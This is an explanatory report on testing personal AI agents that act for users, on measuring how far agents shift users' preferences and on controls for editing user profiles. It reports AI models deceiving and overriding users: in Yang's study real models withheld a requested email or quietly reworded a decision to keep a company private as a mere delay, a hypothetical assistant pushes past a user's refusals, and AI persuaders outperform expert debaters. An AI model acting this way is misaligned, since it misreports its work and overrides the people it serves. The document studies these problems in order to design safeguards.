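Other evidence suggests that models can reproduce human biases. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) studied status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. In the study, 1,100 people chatted with a bot that then asked them to make a decision, such as how to divide a safety budget between cars and highways. When the bot described a 60/40 split as the current policy, 51% chose the 60/40 split, but only 14% did when the current policy was an even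 split.

GPT-4.1 received each participant's demographic details and the chat up to the decision. As a group, its simulated participants showed status quo bias in the budget decision and in a choice between two jobs, as the people did. But the size of the bias was often wrong. In the job decision, the measured effect was 0.46 for people and 2.78 for the model, on a scale that ends at about 3.14. GPT-5 reproduced the pattern less reliably. When the researchers told the models to be highly susceptible to bias, they also showed it in an investment decision where Pilli and Nallur report none among people. (The choice rates printed for that decision look more like a strong bias, so this comparison is uncertain.)

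The model was much less successful at predicting individuals' choices. At best it was right 68.5% of the time, and that accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers replaced the person's side of the chat with random text. So the model was relying mostly on what people in general do, perhaps because the short chats revealed little about each person.

The two studies may be compatible, because Pilli and Nallur adapted decisions from a well-known experiment, and the model may have learned the usual result from its training data. The digital twins likewise showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but not in the new one. If this explanation is right, an agent may leave out a bias that its user has, or attribute to her a well-known bias that she doesn't have. Testers should therefore use new situations, because a model may do well on a textbook example without representing any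 particular person.

### Following a preference that has changed

An agent that represents Ines well today may stop doing so after she has a child or loses her job. For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) measured how much preferences change around such events. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys. In each, they described a new experience planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. They rated the same preferences again in the next survey.

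The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This happened after 17.5% of the 470 events they analysed (95% interval 13.2% to 21.9%). With a threshold of one point, the figure was about 70%. These estimates don't subtract the amount that ratings move when nothing happens, so the events didn't necessarily cause all the changes. The participants were also unusual, since nearly all were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

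Li and colleagues used these results to build a test for models. It contains six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users. In one example, a user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. She mentions the new job but never says that her preference has changed. The model must later choose which of five replies suits her now. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually suits the old preference.

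Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 25 models in the main comparison, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers had kept only the questions that five models got wrong when they weren't given the conversations, so a reply that merely sounded sensible was often wrong.

All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average difference was only 2.7 percentage points. When they were wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong replies. Outdated preferences therefore explain only a small part of the low scores, since the models also struggled with unchanged ones.

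A further experiment gives better evidence about why models miss a change. For 200 questions, the researchers gave two newer models only the relevant conversations. Both scored lower than they did with the full history. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% instead of 28.5%, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.0% instead of 63.5%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated her new preference then raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. Even when the models had the conversation about the event, they often failed to infer what the event meant for the user's preferences.

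People could usually make this inference. When three annotators saw a user's old preference and what she had said about the event, a majority picked the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases. Their task was easier, though, because they knew which preference to consider. A language model had also invented the intended answers, and a real person might react to the same event differently.

When its user starts a new job or falls ill, an agent should ask her whether her preferences have changed rather than rewrite them each time. If large changes are as uncommon as they were among the 160 people, the rewrites would usually be wrong. Asking would also give the agent the kind of explicit statement that helped the models most.

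### A blind test with 20 decisions

Ines could test her agent with a procedure like this, ideally with someone else's help:

1. The tester writes 20 new decisions about money that she and the agent have never discussed. Each allows the answer "undecided".
2. Ines answers them before seeing any of the agent's answers.
3. The agent answers without access to hers. The same model also answers with the same instructions but no personal data.
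4. Two weeks later, Ines answers again, in a different order and without looking at her earlier answers.

Suppose the results are as follows:

| Compared with Ines's first answers | Matches out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Her agent | 16 |
| The same model without her data | 15 |
| Ines herself, two weeks later | 17 |

The model matched Ines's choices 16 times, but it would have matched them 15 times without knowing anything about her, because many people would make the same choices. Her personal data therefore added one match, so the score of 16 alone is weak evidence that the agent knows her well.

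Ines repeated only 17 of her 20 first answers, perhaps because she was tired on one of the days or cared little about some of the choices. An agent can't be expected to reproduce answers that she wouldn't repeat, so the natural ceiling is 17 rather than 20. Peng and colleagues describe an earlier study of digital twins that made the same kind of adjustment. Its twins were 72% accurate, which was 88% of the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers. By that measure, Ines's agent scores 16/17, or 94%, but the model without her data scores 88%.

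An agent can legitimately score slightly above this ceiling. Suppose every decision has two options and Ines gives her usual answer 92% of the time. Two sets of her answers would then match about 17 times out of 20, while an agent that always gave her usual answer would match her first set about 18 times. A score of 18 could therefore be genuine, but if the agent scores 20, the tester should check whether it had seen her answers.

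One extra match could also be luck. The agent may have been right on three decisions where the model without her data was wrong, and wrong on two where that model was right. If the data made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the agent would occur half the time. Even with 200 decisions and a split of 30 to 20, a result at least as favourable as that split would occur about one time in ten.

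The tester should also run the agent several times, because its answers can vary. In *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents order goods and book travel for 56 invented users whose preferences change. With access to the full history, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in 46% of attempts, but it succeeded all four times on only 27% of the tasks.

A tester needs to score user-authorised edits separately. If Alice has told her assistant to refuse burgers on Fridays, a test that compares its choices with her cravings would penalise it for doing what she asked. The tester should list such instructions beforehand and check whether the agent follows them.

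### One-sided errors and many users

Ines's agent disagreed with her on four decisions. If it was too bold twice and too cautious twice, the errors may partly cancel out. If it was too bold all four times, it may be pushing her savings towards more risk than she wants, even though its score is 16 either way. Four errors would all fall on the same side by chance one time in eight, so seeing that pattern is a reason to test further. With ten errors, the chance would be one in 512.

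This check works only if the agent could have erred in either direction. If Ines chose the cautious option in all 20 decisions, any clear error by the agent would be a choice that was too bold. The test should therefore include about as many decisions where she is likely to take the risk as decisions where she isn't. The tester should also consider how much harm each error would do, because one wrong decision about her pension could matter more than 16 correct ones about small purchases.

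Some failures are visible only across many users. Suppose 100 people answer a question about sharing their data, with 55 in favour and 45 against, while 95 of their agents are in favour. At most 60 agents can match their users. All 55 people in favour may still be satisfied, and each user whose agent is wrong may think that only their own agent made a mistake. The provider can detect this by comparing the spread of the agents' answers with the spread of the users' answers. Peng and colleagues' digital twins had a narrower spread than the people on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

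The same comparison can reveal a bias that the agents share. The digital twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts and described targeted online advertising as less intrusive. A provider might welcome both attitudes in its customers' agents, so someone independent of the provider should check for this kind of bias.

A provider can test in a similar way whether agents drop their users' biases. It can tell half the users they are already on energy plan A and the other half they are on plan B, then ask everyone to choose between the two. Each user's agent gets the same information and faces the same choice. If users keep their current plan much more often than their agents do, the agents are dropping a bias that nobody asked them to correct.

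Average accuracy across users can hide differences between groups. Peng and colleagues found that the digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. A provider could therefore report a good overall score while its agents represented poorer users less accurately, so it should publish results for each group.

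## Measuring and limiting how far the agent changes its user

An agent's score on a blind test can improve because the agent has learned more about its user or because the user's choices have moved towards the agent's. Either could explain why Ines's agent, for example, matches 16 of her 20 choices this year and 18 next year. Comparing her answers from the two years shows whether her choices changed, but not whether the agent caused the change.

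### What would have happened anyway

Ines might have become bolder without the agent, because she got a raise or because share prices went up. To attribute the change to the agent, a researcher needs a baseline, which is an estimate of how she would have changed without it. Nobody can observe this for Ines, since she can't both use the agent and go without it in the same year. But a researcher can estimate it for a group by giving the agent to some people and withholding it from others.

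A study of how far an agent changes its users should decide by lottery who gets the agent. People who sign up for an investment agent may already be growing more interested in stocks, so their views might have changed faster than other people's even without it. A lottery makes two large groups, one with the agent and one without, alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the agent is the likely cause.

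Researchers should ask both groups the same questions before introducing the agent and several times afterwards. The first answers show whether the lottery produced uneven groups by chance, and the later ones show whether the effect is still growing. The last measurement should come weeks or months after people stop discussing the subject with the agent, because opinions given right after a conversation may not last.

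Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, recommend treating a chatbot as an intervention and measuring its effects on people with the tools of behavioural science. They also list the weaknesses of randomised trials. Participants have to use the chatbot on a schedule, and some drop out. Those who remain know that researchers are logging their conversations, so they may talk differently from ordinary users. A trial can therefore show correctly what caused a change but give a wrong estimate of its size in everyday use.

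### A month of talking to ChatGPT

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used much of this design to study whether people would rather discuss their emotions with an AI or a human. In two experiments, people recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then assigned partners largely at random, regardless of what people had chosen, and each pair chatted by text for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the researchers instructed both to listen supportively.

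Among the 944 people in the analysis, the AI conversations got clearly better ratings than the human ones only from people who had chosen an AI. The conversations also affected whom people wanted to talk to about their next significant emotional experience. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% said they would pick an AI, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. This difference appeared whether people had originally wanted an AI or a human.

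Most of this 25-point gap seems to come from people who wanted an AI less after talking to a stranger, perhaps because the stranger was less judgmental than they had expected. By the paper's own counts, the share choosing an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5% in that group, while in the AI group it rose by only about 2 points, from about 68%. The wording of the options also changed slightly between the two questions. Measuring how far each kind of conversation moved people would require a third group that had no conversation.

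The researchers also ran a longer study with OpenAI that more closely resembled using a personal agent. Its 981 participants used ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal subjects, non-personal subjects or anything they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick both an AI and a human.

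| Assigned subject | Would choose an AI, day 1 | Would choose an AI, day 28 | Change for AI | Change for a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 points | −10.3 points |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 points | −5.4 points |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 points | −1.5 points |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | +6.5 points | −5.6 points |

After adjustment for people's starting preferences, the odds of choosing an AI on day 28 were about 3.0 times as high in the personal group (95% interval 2.1 to 4.4) and about 2.3 times as high in the open-ended group (1.6 to 3.3) as in the non-personal group. The open-ended group moved nearly as far as the personal group, although a classifier put only 9.6% of its conversations under emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. Shi and colleagues say the shift happened only when conversations turned personal.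 A little personal talk may be enough to cause it, or something else about unrestricted use may matter.

Compared with non-personal conversations, personal ones moved people 12.8 points towards AI. This doesn't measure the effect of using an AI, because everyone in the study used ChatGPT. The groups also differed at the start, and the analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, so dropouts may have made the groups less alike than they were after random assignment. The paper reports no measurement after day 28, so the shift may have faded.

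The study is still good evidence that an AI can influence people without anyone intending it. It set out to measure how daily conversations affect people's preferences. The researchers gave the personal group a subject to discuss each day and let the open-ended group choose its own, and both groups moved towards AI. People whose ChatGPT more often validated their feelings were more likely to choose an AI at the end, but this correlation may not be causal, because people who seek support also get more validation. An auditor searching these chats for attempts at persuasion might find only sympathetic replies.

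Some of the change may be learning. In the two experiments, people who talked to an AI found it about one point more supportive, on a seven-point scale, than they had expected. Someone who tries a new café and likes it has also changed her preferences, and few people would object to that.

The café comparison also shows why the result may not extend to other preferences. Talking with an AI gave people a sample of what they were choosing, but a month of chatting about their problems would not give them a sample of stocks, vegetarian food or a political party. The study also does not show that anyone turned away from friends, because it recorded only what people said they would choose.

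### Persuasion on purpose

Experiments in which researchers tell an AI to persuade people provide evidence about other opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that discussed a neutral topic, and rated the policy again. Using the neutral chat as a baseline removes any effect of chatting with an AI or answering the same question twice.

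The AI persuaders moved people about 13 points further than the neutral chat. Elite competitive debaters moved them 8.3 points, even though the debaters had chosen the policies and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

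Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. When the researchers limited it to about 50 words per message and made it wait about 90 seconds before replying, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell when claims were false. Making messages shorter and slower is therefore one way to reduce an agent's influence without judging what it says. But the restricted AI still moved people by roughly 10 points, and the same limits would also make it harder to explain something honestly.

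In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 re-rated the policies. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on what they gave. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the original experiments. Even so, treating the same-day result as the lasting effect would have overstated it almost sevenfold.

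Neither figure applies directly to a personal agent. Most participants had only a few conversations, lasting a median of 14 minutes, with a persuader they didn't know. An agent talks to its user every day and may know what worries her. Hackenburg and colleagues say that nobody has established whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. On the other hand, their AI had instructions to change people's minds, which most agents don't have.

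### Signs of lost control in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used language models to check the conversations for signs that a user could come to hold false beliefs, was handing moral judgements to Claude, or was letting Claude make decisions that depended on the user's own values.

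Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such cases a day. Risk also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

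These figures count conversations where the user could lose control. Far fewer showed that the user had lost it. In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, the user did something that seemed to go against their own values, such as sending a partner a message that Claude had drafted and then saying "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case in which Claude had distorted a user's value judgements, but their method would miss a distortion unless the user noticed it and mentioned it in the same conversation.

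The study can't show how far the agent changes its users, because it has no control group and doesn't follow users from one conversation to the next. Someone who told Claude about a plot against him may have believed in it for years beforehand. The study also found that risky conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but a different mix of people may have been sending feedback by then. An analysis like this can still show a provider where a randomised trial is most needed, which here would be personal relationships and health.

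### Five limits on influence

A provider that has measured its agent's influence must still decide how much to allow. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that an agent should try to improve its user's well-being only in ways that satisfy five constraints. They present this as a sketch and have not tested it.

| Constraint | What it requires | How Ines's agent could break it |
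|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Her short-term wants, goals, identity and values don't come into too much conflict | It encourages exciting trades that clash with her wish to provide for her children |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back, she wouldn't clearly prefer a different course that was readily available | It talks her into 80% stocks, and at 70 she wishes it hadn't |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay within a set distance of the baseline | It sends her two years of articles about long-term growth, and her views move far from where they would have been |
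| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape her preferences don't grow, on average | It leaves her believing that stocks always recover within a year |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the agent is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open | It puts her savings into a fund with high exit fees while she is undecided |

For bounded influence, let θₜ be the user's preferences at time t, π the agent's policy and π₀ the baseline policy. The agent's influence at time t is the distance d between the preferences expected under each policy:

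Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]).

Two limits apply to it:

Δ(t) ≤ δmax at every t, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B.

Here δmax caps the gap at any one time, and B is a budget for the whole period. Kanwal and Tran describe δmax as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula would allow an agent to open the largest permitted gap overnight and then hold it. To limit speed, the designer would also have to cap how much the gap grows between measurements.

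Reflective endorsement has a simpler formula:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

Here τ is everything that happened up to the final time T, and θ_T is the user's preferences at T. D measures how dissatisfied she is with what happened, judged by those final preferences, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate.

Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave others to choose the distances, the baseline and all the limits. The formulas can't be applied until someone does, and an example shows how much depends on these choices.

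### Eight points against a limit of five

Suppose 2,000 people apply for an agent like Ines's. A lottery gives half of them the agent now and puts the other half on a waiting list for six months. Every month, the provider asks both groups whether most of a person's pension should be in stocks. The provider has set a rule that the agent may shift the answers by at most 5 percentage points.

| Month | Users in favour | Waiting list in favour | Gap |
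|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 1 | 42% | 41% | 1 |
| 2 | 44% | 42% | 2 |
| 3 | 47% | 43% | 4 |
| 4 | 48% | 43% | 5 |
| 5 | 51% | 44% | 7 |
| 6 | 52% | 44% | 8 |

Support among users rose by 12 points. It also rose by 4 points among people on the waiting list, perhaps because the market did well, so the provider attributes the remaining 8 points to the agent. The agent has been over the 5-point limit since the fifth month.

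The monthly gaps add up to 27, and this total is compared with the budget B. Weekly surveys would have produced a total about four times as large for the same influence, so B is meaningful only if the provider also fixes how often it surveys users. The total also keeps growing after the influence stops growing. An agent that created a gap of 2 points and then changed nothing else would still reach a budget of 20 within ten months.

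With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the final gap is about 4.4 points, so the true influence could be anywhere from about 3.6 to 12.4. The agent therefore fails if the provider has to show that it is within the limit, but passes if a critic has to show that it is over. With 4,000 people in each group, the range would narrow to about 5.8 to 10.2, and the agent would fail either way. The rule therefore needs to state which side has the burden of proof and how large the trial must be.

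An agent that produces a gap of 8 points may have affected more than 8 users in 100. For example, it may have won over 20 and put off 12. The formula compares averages, so changes in opposite directions cancel out, and an agent that made bold investors bolder and cautious ones more cautious could score zero. To detect this, the provider should also compare the spread of opinions in each group, and look separately at users who started out cautious and those who started out bold. Even then, the provider can't tell whether the agent changed Ines. The limit protects users as a group, but an individual may have changed far more than the average.

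For the delayed measurement, the provider could stop the agent from discussing investments with a random half of its users for three months. If the gap among them then fell from 8 points to 2, most of the effect would depend on the conversations continuing. The provider should still report both figures, because some users may have moved their pensions when the agent's influence was at its highest, and a later change of opinion wouldn't automatically reverse those transfers.

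### Who chooses the baseline

The provider could object that the waiting list is the wrong comparison, since people who want help with a pension would otherwise see a human adviser. If a third group saw advisers and support in that group reached 50%, the agent's influence would be 2 points, well within the limit, even though the agent had behaved the same way. Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline to vary, suggesting minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education.

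Comparing the agent with no agent shows how far it changes people, and comparing it with an adviser shows whether it changes them more than the help they might otherwise have had. A provider can report both comparisons, but only one can be used to determine whether the agent passes. Someone with no stake in the result should choose that comparison before the trial starts, because afterwards everyone will know which result each one gives.

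Yearly trials can miss influence that builds up over long use. Suppose the provider tests the agent on new applicants each year, and it passes every time with an influence of 4 points. If the effect accumulates, someone who has used the agent for ten years could be 40 points from where she would have been. To measure this directly, the provider would need people willing to go ten years without an agent. Their friends, employers and newspapers would probably be using agents by then, so the baseline would also contain AI influence. A more practical approach is to keep the agent off one randomly chosen subject for each user, such as investments or diet, and compare them over several years with users whose agents do cover that subject.

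### Changes the user wants

Suppose that after six months, 30% of smokers with an agent have lost the wish to smoke, compared with 10% of those without one. The agent's influence is 20 percentage points, four times the limit, so the rule, taken literally, would require the agent to help less. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline without intervention doesn't work for problems such as addiction, where leaving someone's preferences alone may preserve the harm.

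The cap could instead count only changes that the user hasn't authorised, so that it limits steering rather than all influence. If a smoker asked for help quitting, the calculation would leave out his wish to smoke but include his other preferences. If daily encouragement also made him less inclined to confide in his friends, that change would still count, because he asked only for help with smoking. The study with OpenAI makes this kind of side effect plausible.

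An agent could exploit this exemption by prompting requests. If it asks Ines every evening whether she would like to feel calmer about investing, she may eventually say yes. The provider can measure this by asking users and people on the waiting list the same neutral question about whether they want such help. If 30% of users and 10% of the waiting list say they want to become bolder investors, the agent has probably prompted many of those users' requests, and they shouldn't qualify for the exemption.

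The exemption doesn't cover smokers who haven't asked for anything. Epistemic integrity allows the agent to correct a smoker's false belief that light cigarettes are safe, which may make him want to quit. The distance formula counts this influence the same way as nagging. The cap therefore works better as a trigger for investigation than as an automatic ban. When the gap passes 5 points, someone examines what the agent told people, whether it was true, and whether they had asked to hear it. This brings back the human judgement that the cap was supposed to replace, but only where the agent is having a large effect.

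### Asking someone the agent has changed

A provider might instead ask users whether they are happy with how their views have developed. If 90% say yes, the agent meets the reflective endorsement constraint, but the users it has won over are judging it by the preferences it gave them. Used alone, the constraint has the same flaw as training an agent on the user's final preferences.

*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026), a conceptual paper without data, describes an invented case in which an exhausted employee tells an assistant several times that she doesn't want to write a report that night. The assistant keeps returning to the report until she gives in. They finish it in half an hour, and she feels proud and trusts the assistant more. A survey the next morning would record her approval, but not that the assistant had overridden her refusals.

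The Claude conversations suggest that this problem also occurs in real use. Users gave a thumbs-up to the risky conversations more often than to conversations in general. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them and expressed no regret. But users who had sent messages drafted by Claude often expressed regret, and many of them had since been rejected or blocked by the recipient. People may be more likely to notice a bad influence when something outside the conversation contradicts it. If so, the absence of regret is only weak evidence in an agent's favour, even though regret is useful evidence against it.

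One reply is that the five constraints are meant to work together. If bounded influence keeps the agent's effect small, the agent will have barely changed the standards of most people who give their approval. This helps the provider judge the agent's effect on users in general, but not its effect on the few users it changed a great deal, whose approval is the most suspect.

People on the waiting list offer a better check, because they are similar to the users but the agent hasn't influenced them. The provider can show these people a record of what the agent told a consenting user and how her views changed, and ask whether they would accept the same treatment. If 90% of users approve and only 35% of the waiting list do, the agent may have shifted its users' standards. The users may also know something that the others don't, such as how much calmer they feel. Telling the waiting list about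 these benefits would remove only part of that difference, because a description can't fully replace the experience.

Users may also judge more independently if they stop discussing investments with the agent for a while, since most of the effect in the persuasion experiments had faded within months. Hearing the opposing case from another source during that time may help further. Kanwal and Tran similarly mention requiring endorsement over a period instead of on a single date. But they also cite research showing that people come to value an option more after choosing it. A user who has already moved her pension may defend the decision long after the agent's arguments have worn off, so the provider should ask for her verdict before she makes a change that would be hard to reverse.

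## Letting the user see, correct and undo edits

Ines and Alice depend on the product's controls to fix one user's profile. A trial can show that an agent moves its users by eight points on average, but it can't make that correction. A user meets the controls roughly in this order: a profile she can read, notice of a proposed edit, a chance to approve or refuse it, a history of changes, a way to reverse them, and a way to act without the profile.

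### A profile the user can read

Users can correct a system's wrong guesses about them only if they can find those guesses in a readable profile. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) describe a system that their employer, Meta, runs on Instagram and Facebook. A language model reads a person's recent activity and proposes interests such as painting or reality TV. The system drops proposals with too little support in the person's history and shows the person some of the rest in an editable list. When 393 users rated 7,261 of the displayed interests, they judged about 88.5% of them accurate.

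The reasons for rejecting the others show that a profile can be wrong even when good evidence supports it. In 41% of rejections, the user had viewed such content without being interested in it. In another 29%, the interest had been temporary.

A profile can also look accurate because it leaves a lot out. Guo and colleagues compared profiles with a reference profile written by a language model. Requiring three supporting events for each interest, instead of none, raised the share of a profile's interests that matched the reference from 69.9% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of the reference's interests that appeared in the profile from 46.2% to 28.7%. The user sees only part of this filtered profile, and the recommender has other internal data that she can't read.

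She may also agree with an entry without foreseeing how the agent will use it. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, described this problem in Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*. He told a chatbot about his separation from his wife so that it would leave her out of a planned trip. It then brought up the divorce when he asked for help with his schedule and when he complained about work. It also mentioned his goal of losing weight when he was looking for restaurants on a trip, where he didn't intend to diet.

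Both memories were true. But Del Rosario had mentioned the separation for one purpose, and the chatbot treated it as relevant to everything. The memory of his diet was out of date, at least during the trip. Each entry therefore needs a date and a scope, for example "separated; use only for travel bookings". It should also record whom the fact is about. In a hypothetical example from the article, a chatbot could mistake a parent's question about a child's symptoms for a sign of the parent's own condition.

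### Changing the text and changing what the system does

Correcting an entry helps only if the system then behaves differently. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tested this with film recommendations. A language model wrote a profile of each person from films they had rated. The researchers then added a sentence to the profile asking for more or less of something, such as mysteries or films in which a dog dies. They tested 94 such features with 10 people each. For each test, the recommender ranked 100 films, half of which had the feature.

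The score was the chance that a film with the feature ranked above one without it. Asking for more of a feature raised this chance by 4.8 percentage points on average, and asking for less lowered it by 2.7. Asking for more moved the ranking in the requested direction for 89 of the 94 features, and asking for less did so for 76. So the edits usually worked, but someone who asked to avoid a subject would hardly have noticed a difference. For example, asking for fewer films in which the dog dies lowered the chance by about 0.1 points.

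When users asked for less of something, one version of the recommender moved films of that kind up by 4.7 points. This version turned the profile and the film descriptions into lists of numbers and looked for similar ones, so mentioning a subject, even to ask for less of it, probably made the profile more similar to films about it. An assistant that searched for restaurants this way might respond to "no burgers" by suggesting more burger places.

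The main version often lacked information about which films had the feature. Adding this information to the film descriptions increased the effect of asking for less of the feature from 2.7 points to 16.8. Alice's assistant would similarly need information about what is in a dish to follow a rule about food.

An edit can change a system's internal state while barely changing its recommendations. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) studied a model that predicts how a person will rate a film from a written profile. They replaced a profile about romantic comedies with one about crime thrillers. The model's internal representation of the user shifted, but its predicted ratings rose slightly and by about the same amount for romance, action and crime films, so the order of the films barely changed.

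Mamie and van den Bergh blame the model's training. The model learned to predict ratings for films that people had already chosen to watch, so its training data included no films that didn't suit the person. It could predict ratings well by learning which people give high ratings and which films receive them. Editing the profile changed the model's estimate of how generously the user rates films, but had almost no effect on what it would recommend.

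Meta's system avoids this by applying each edit at several stages. When a user adds painting as an interest, the system searches for painting videos, raises their ranking and reserves some of the top places for them. On average, users received a matching video on the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added. Some of these videos would have appeared anyway, so Guo and colleagues also removed the stages one after another for randomly chosen users. With all three removed, same-day delivery fell by 33.5 percentage points. The search accounted for 13.7 of those points, the reserved places for 11.1 and the higher ranking for 8.7.

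These are Meta's own measurements, but any provider could use the method. It matters because people tend to trust an agent they have helped to shape, and someone who has just corrected her profile may assume the correction worked.

### Notice that the agent is departing from a request

Notifying users protects them from edits they would have refused. They need this most when the agent is about to do something other than what they just asked for, such as ordering Alice a salad when she asked for a burger.

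Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested what happens without it. In a simulated investment, 360 people worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending a startup. The lead investor then withdrew money, and all the participants chose to pull out and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang scripted the assistant's replies and assigned them at random. The table leaves out a sixth reply, which questioned the decision without citing the earlier work.

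| What the assistant did | Sent the cancellation | Sent a different letter | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Wrote a letter suspending the investment, without saying so | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |
| Asked whether they wanted its opinion first | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% |
| Questioned the decision, citing their earlier reasons | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% |
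| Openly resisted, citing their work together | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% |

Three quarters of the people who received the wrong letter sent it. They were no more likely than people who received the right one to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision. Of the 45 who sent the wrong letter, 11 said they still wanted to cancel. The other 34 said they wanted to suspend, but Yang asked only after they had sent the letter, so it may have changed their minds.

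Many participants may not have cared much about the decision. Even with the obedient assistant, 43.3% ended up preferring to suspend. No real money was at stake, and people might read a letter about their own savings more carefully.

The assistant in this experiment was scripted, but Yang found that real models also make such substitutions. Six models each discussed a planned stock market listing with a simulated founder over ten turns. The founder then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies clearly announced that decision. In 45 replies the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote that the listing was merely paused or delayed. Yang recommends that an assistant tell the user, outside the document, about any important departure from the request and ask the user to approve it. For example, the assistant could write above the letter,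 "You asked to cancel. This letter only suspends the investment."

### Approval, and how far a permission reaches

Approval gives the user a veto, but asking for it can discourage people from doing what they had decided to do. In Yang's experiment, offering an opinion first reduced the share who carried out their decision from 88.3% to 60.7%. Some of those who didn't may have been right to reconsider, but an agent that offered its opinion before every task would leave many of them undone.

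An agent can instead ask for approval only when it detects a risk. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 450 people, each of whom had an agent speak for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. Some participants had to approve every message, and others had an agent that never asked for approval. A third group had to approve only messages in which a second model had detected sensitive information. This group felt more in control than the participants who had to approve every message.

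The third group may also have paid more attention. Among people whose agents knew facts they wanted to keep private, 68% of the third group recognised that the agent had revealed some of those facts, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who approved none. Only about 50 people in each group had such an agent, so the gap between 68% and 62% is about three people and could easily be chance. It is more worrying that nearly four in ten people who had to approve every message missed a leak in a study that took only about 15 minutes.

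The detector raised only 3 false alarms in 2,250 messages but missed 61 leaks, about one in six. When a detector misses something, the user gets no request and has no reason to look.

Users can also avoid repeated requests by giving a standing permission, but it may cover more than they think. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a user who lets an assistant read files and search the web. Six months later, an update adds tools for sending email and tracking behaviour. Without a further check, the assistant can use both as if the user had agreed to them. In the corrected version, the system compares each tool with a dated record of what the user approved, and keeps new kinds of tool off until the user approves them.

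Kochar and colleagues also examined the documentation for 30 AI products and found that it stated what happens by default for only 40% of the privacy settings and actions. For the rest, users can't tell from the documentation what they have permitted by leaving a setting alone.

### A history of changes and a way back

An edit history protects a user who missed a notice or has forgotten what she approved. For each edit, it should show the old entry, the new one, the date, the evidence and who made the change. If Alice's profile now lists fast food as something she enjoys, she could see that the assistant wrote this entry in May and that it replaced her own rule.

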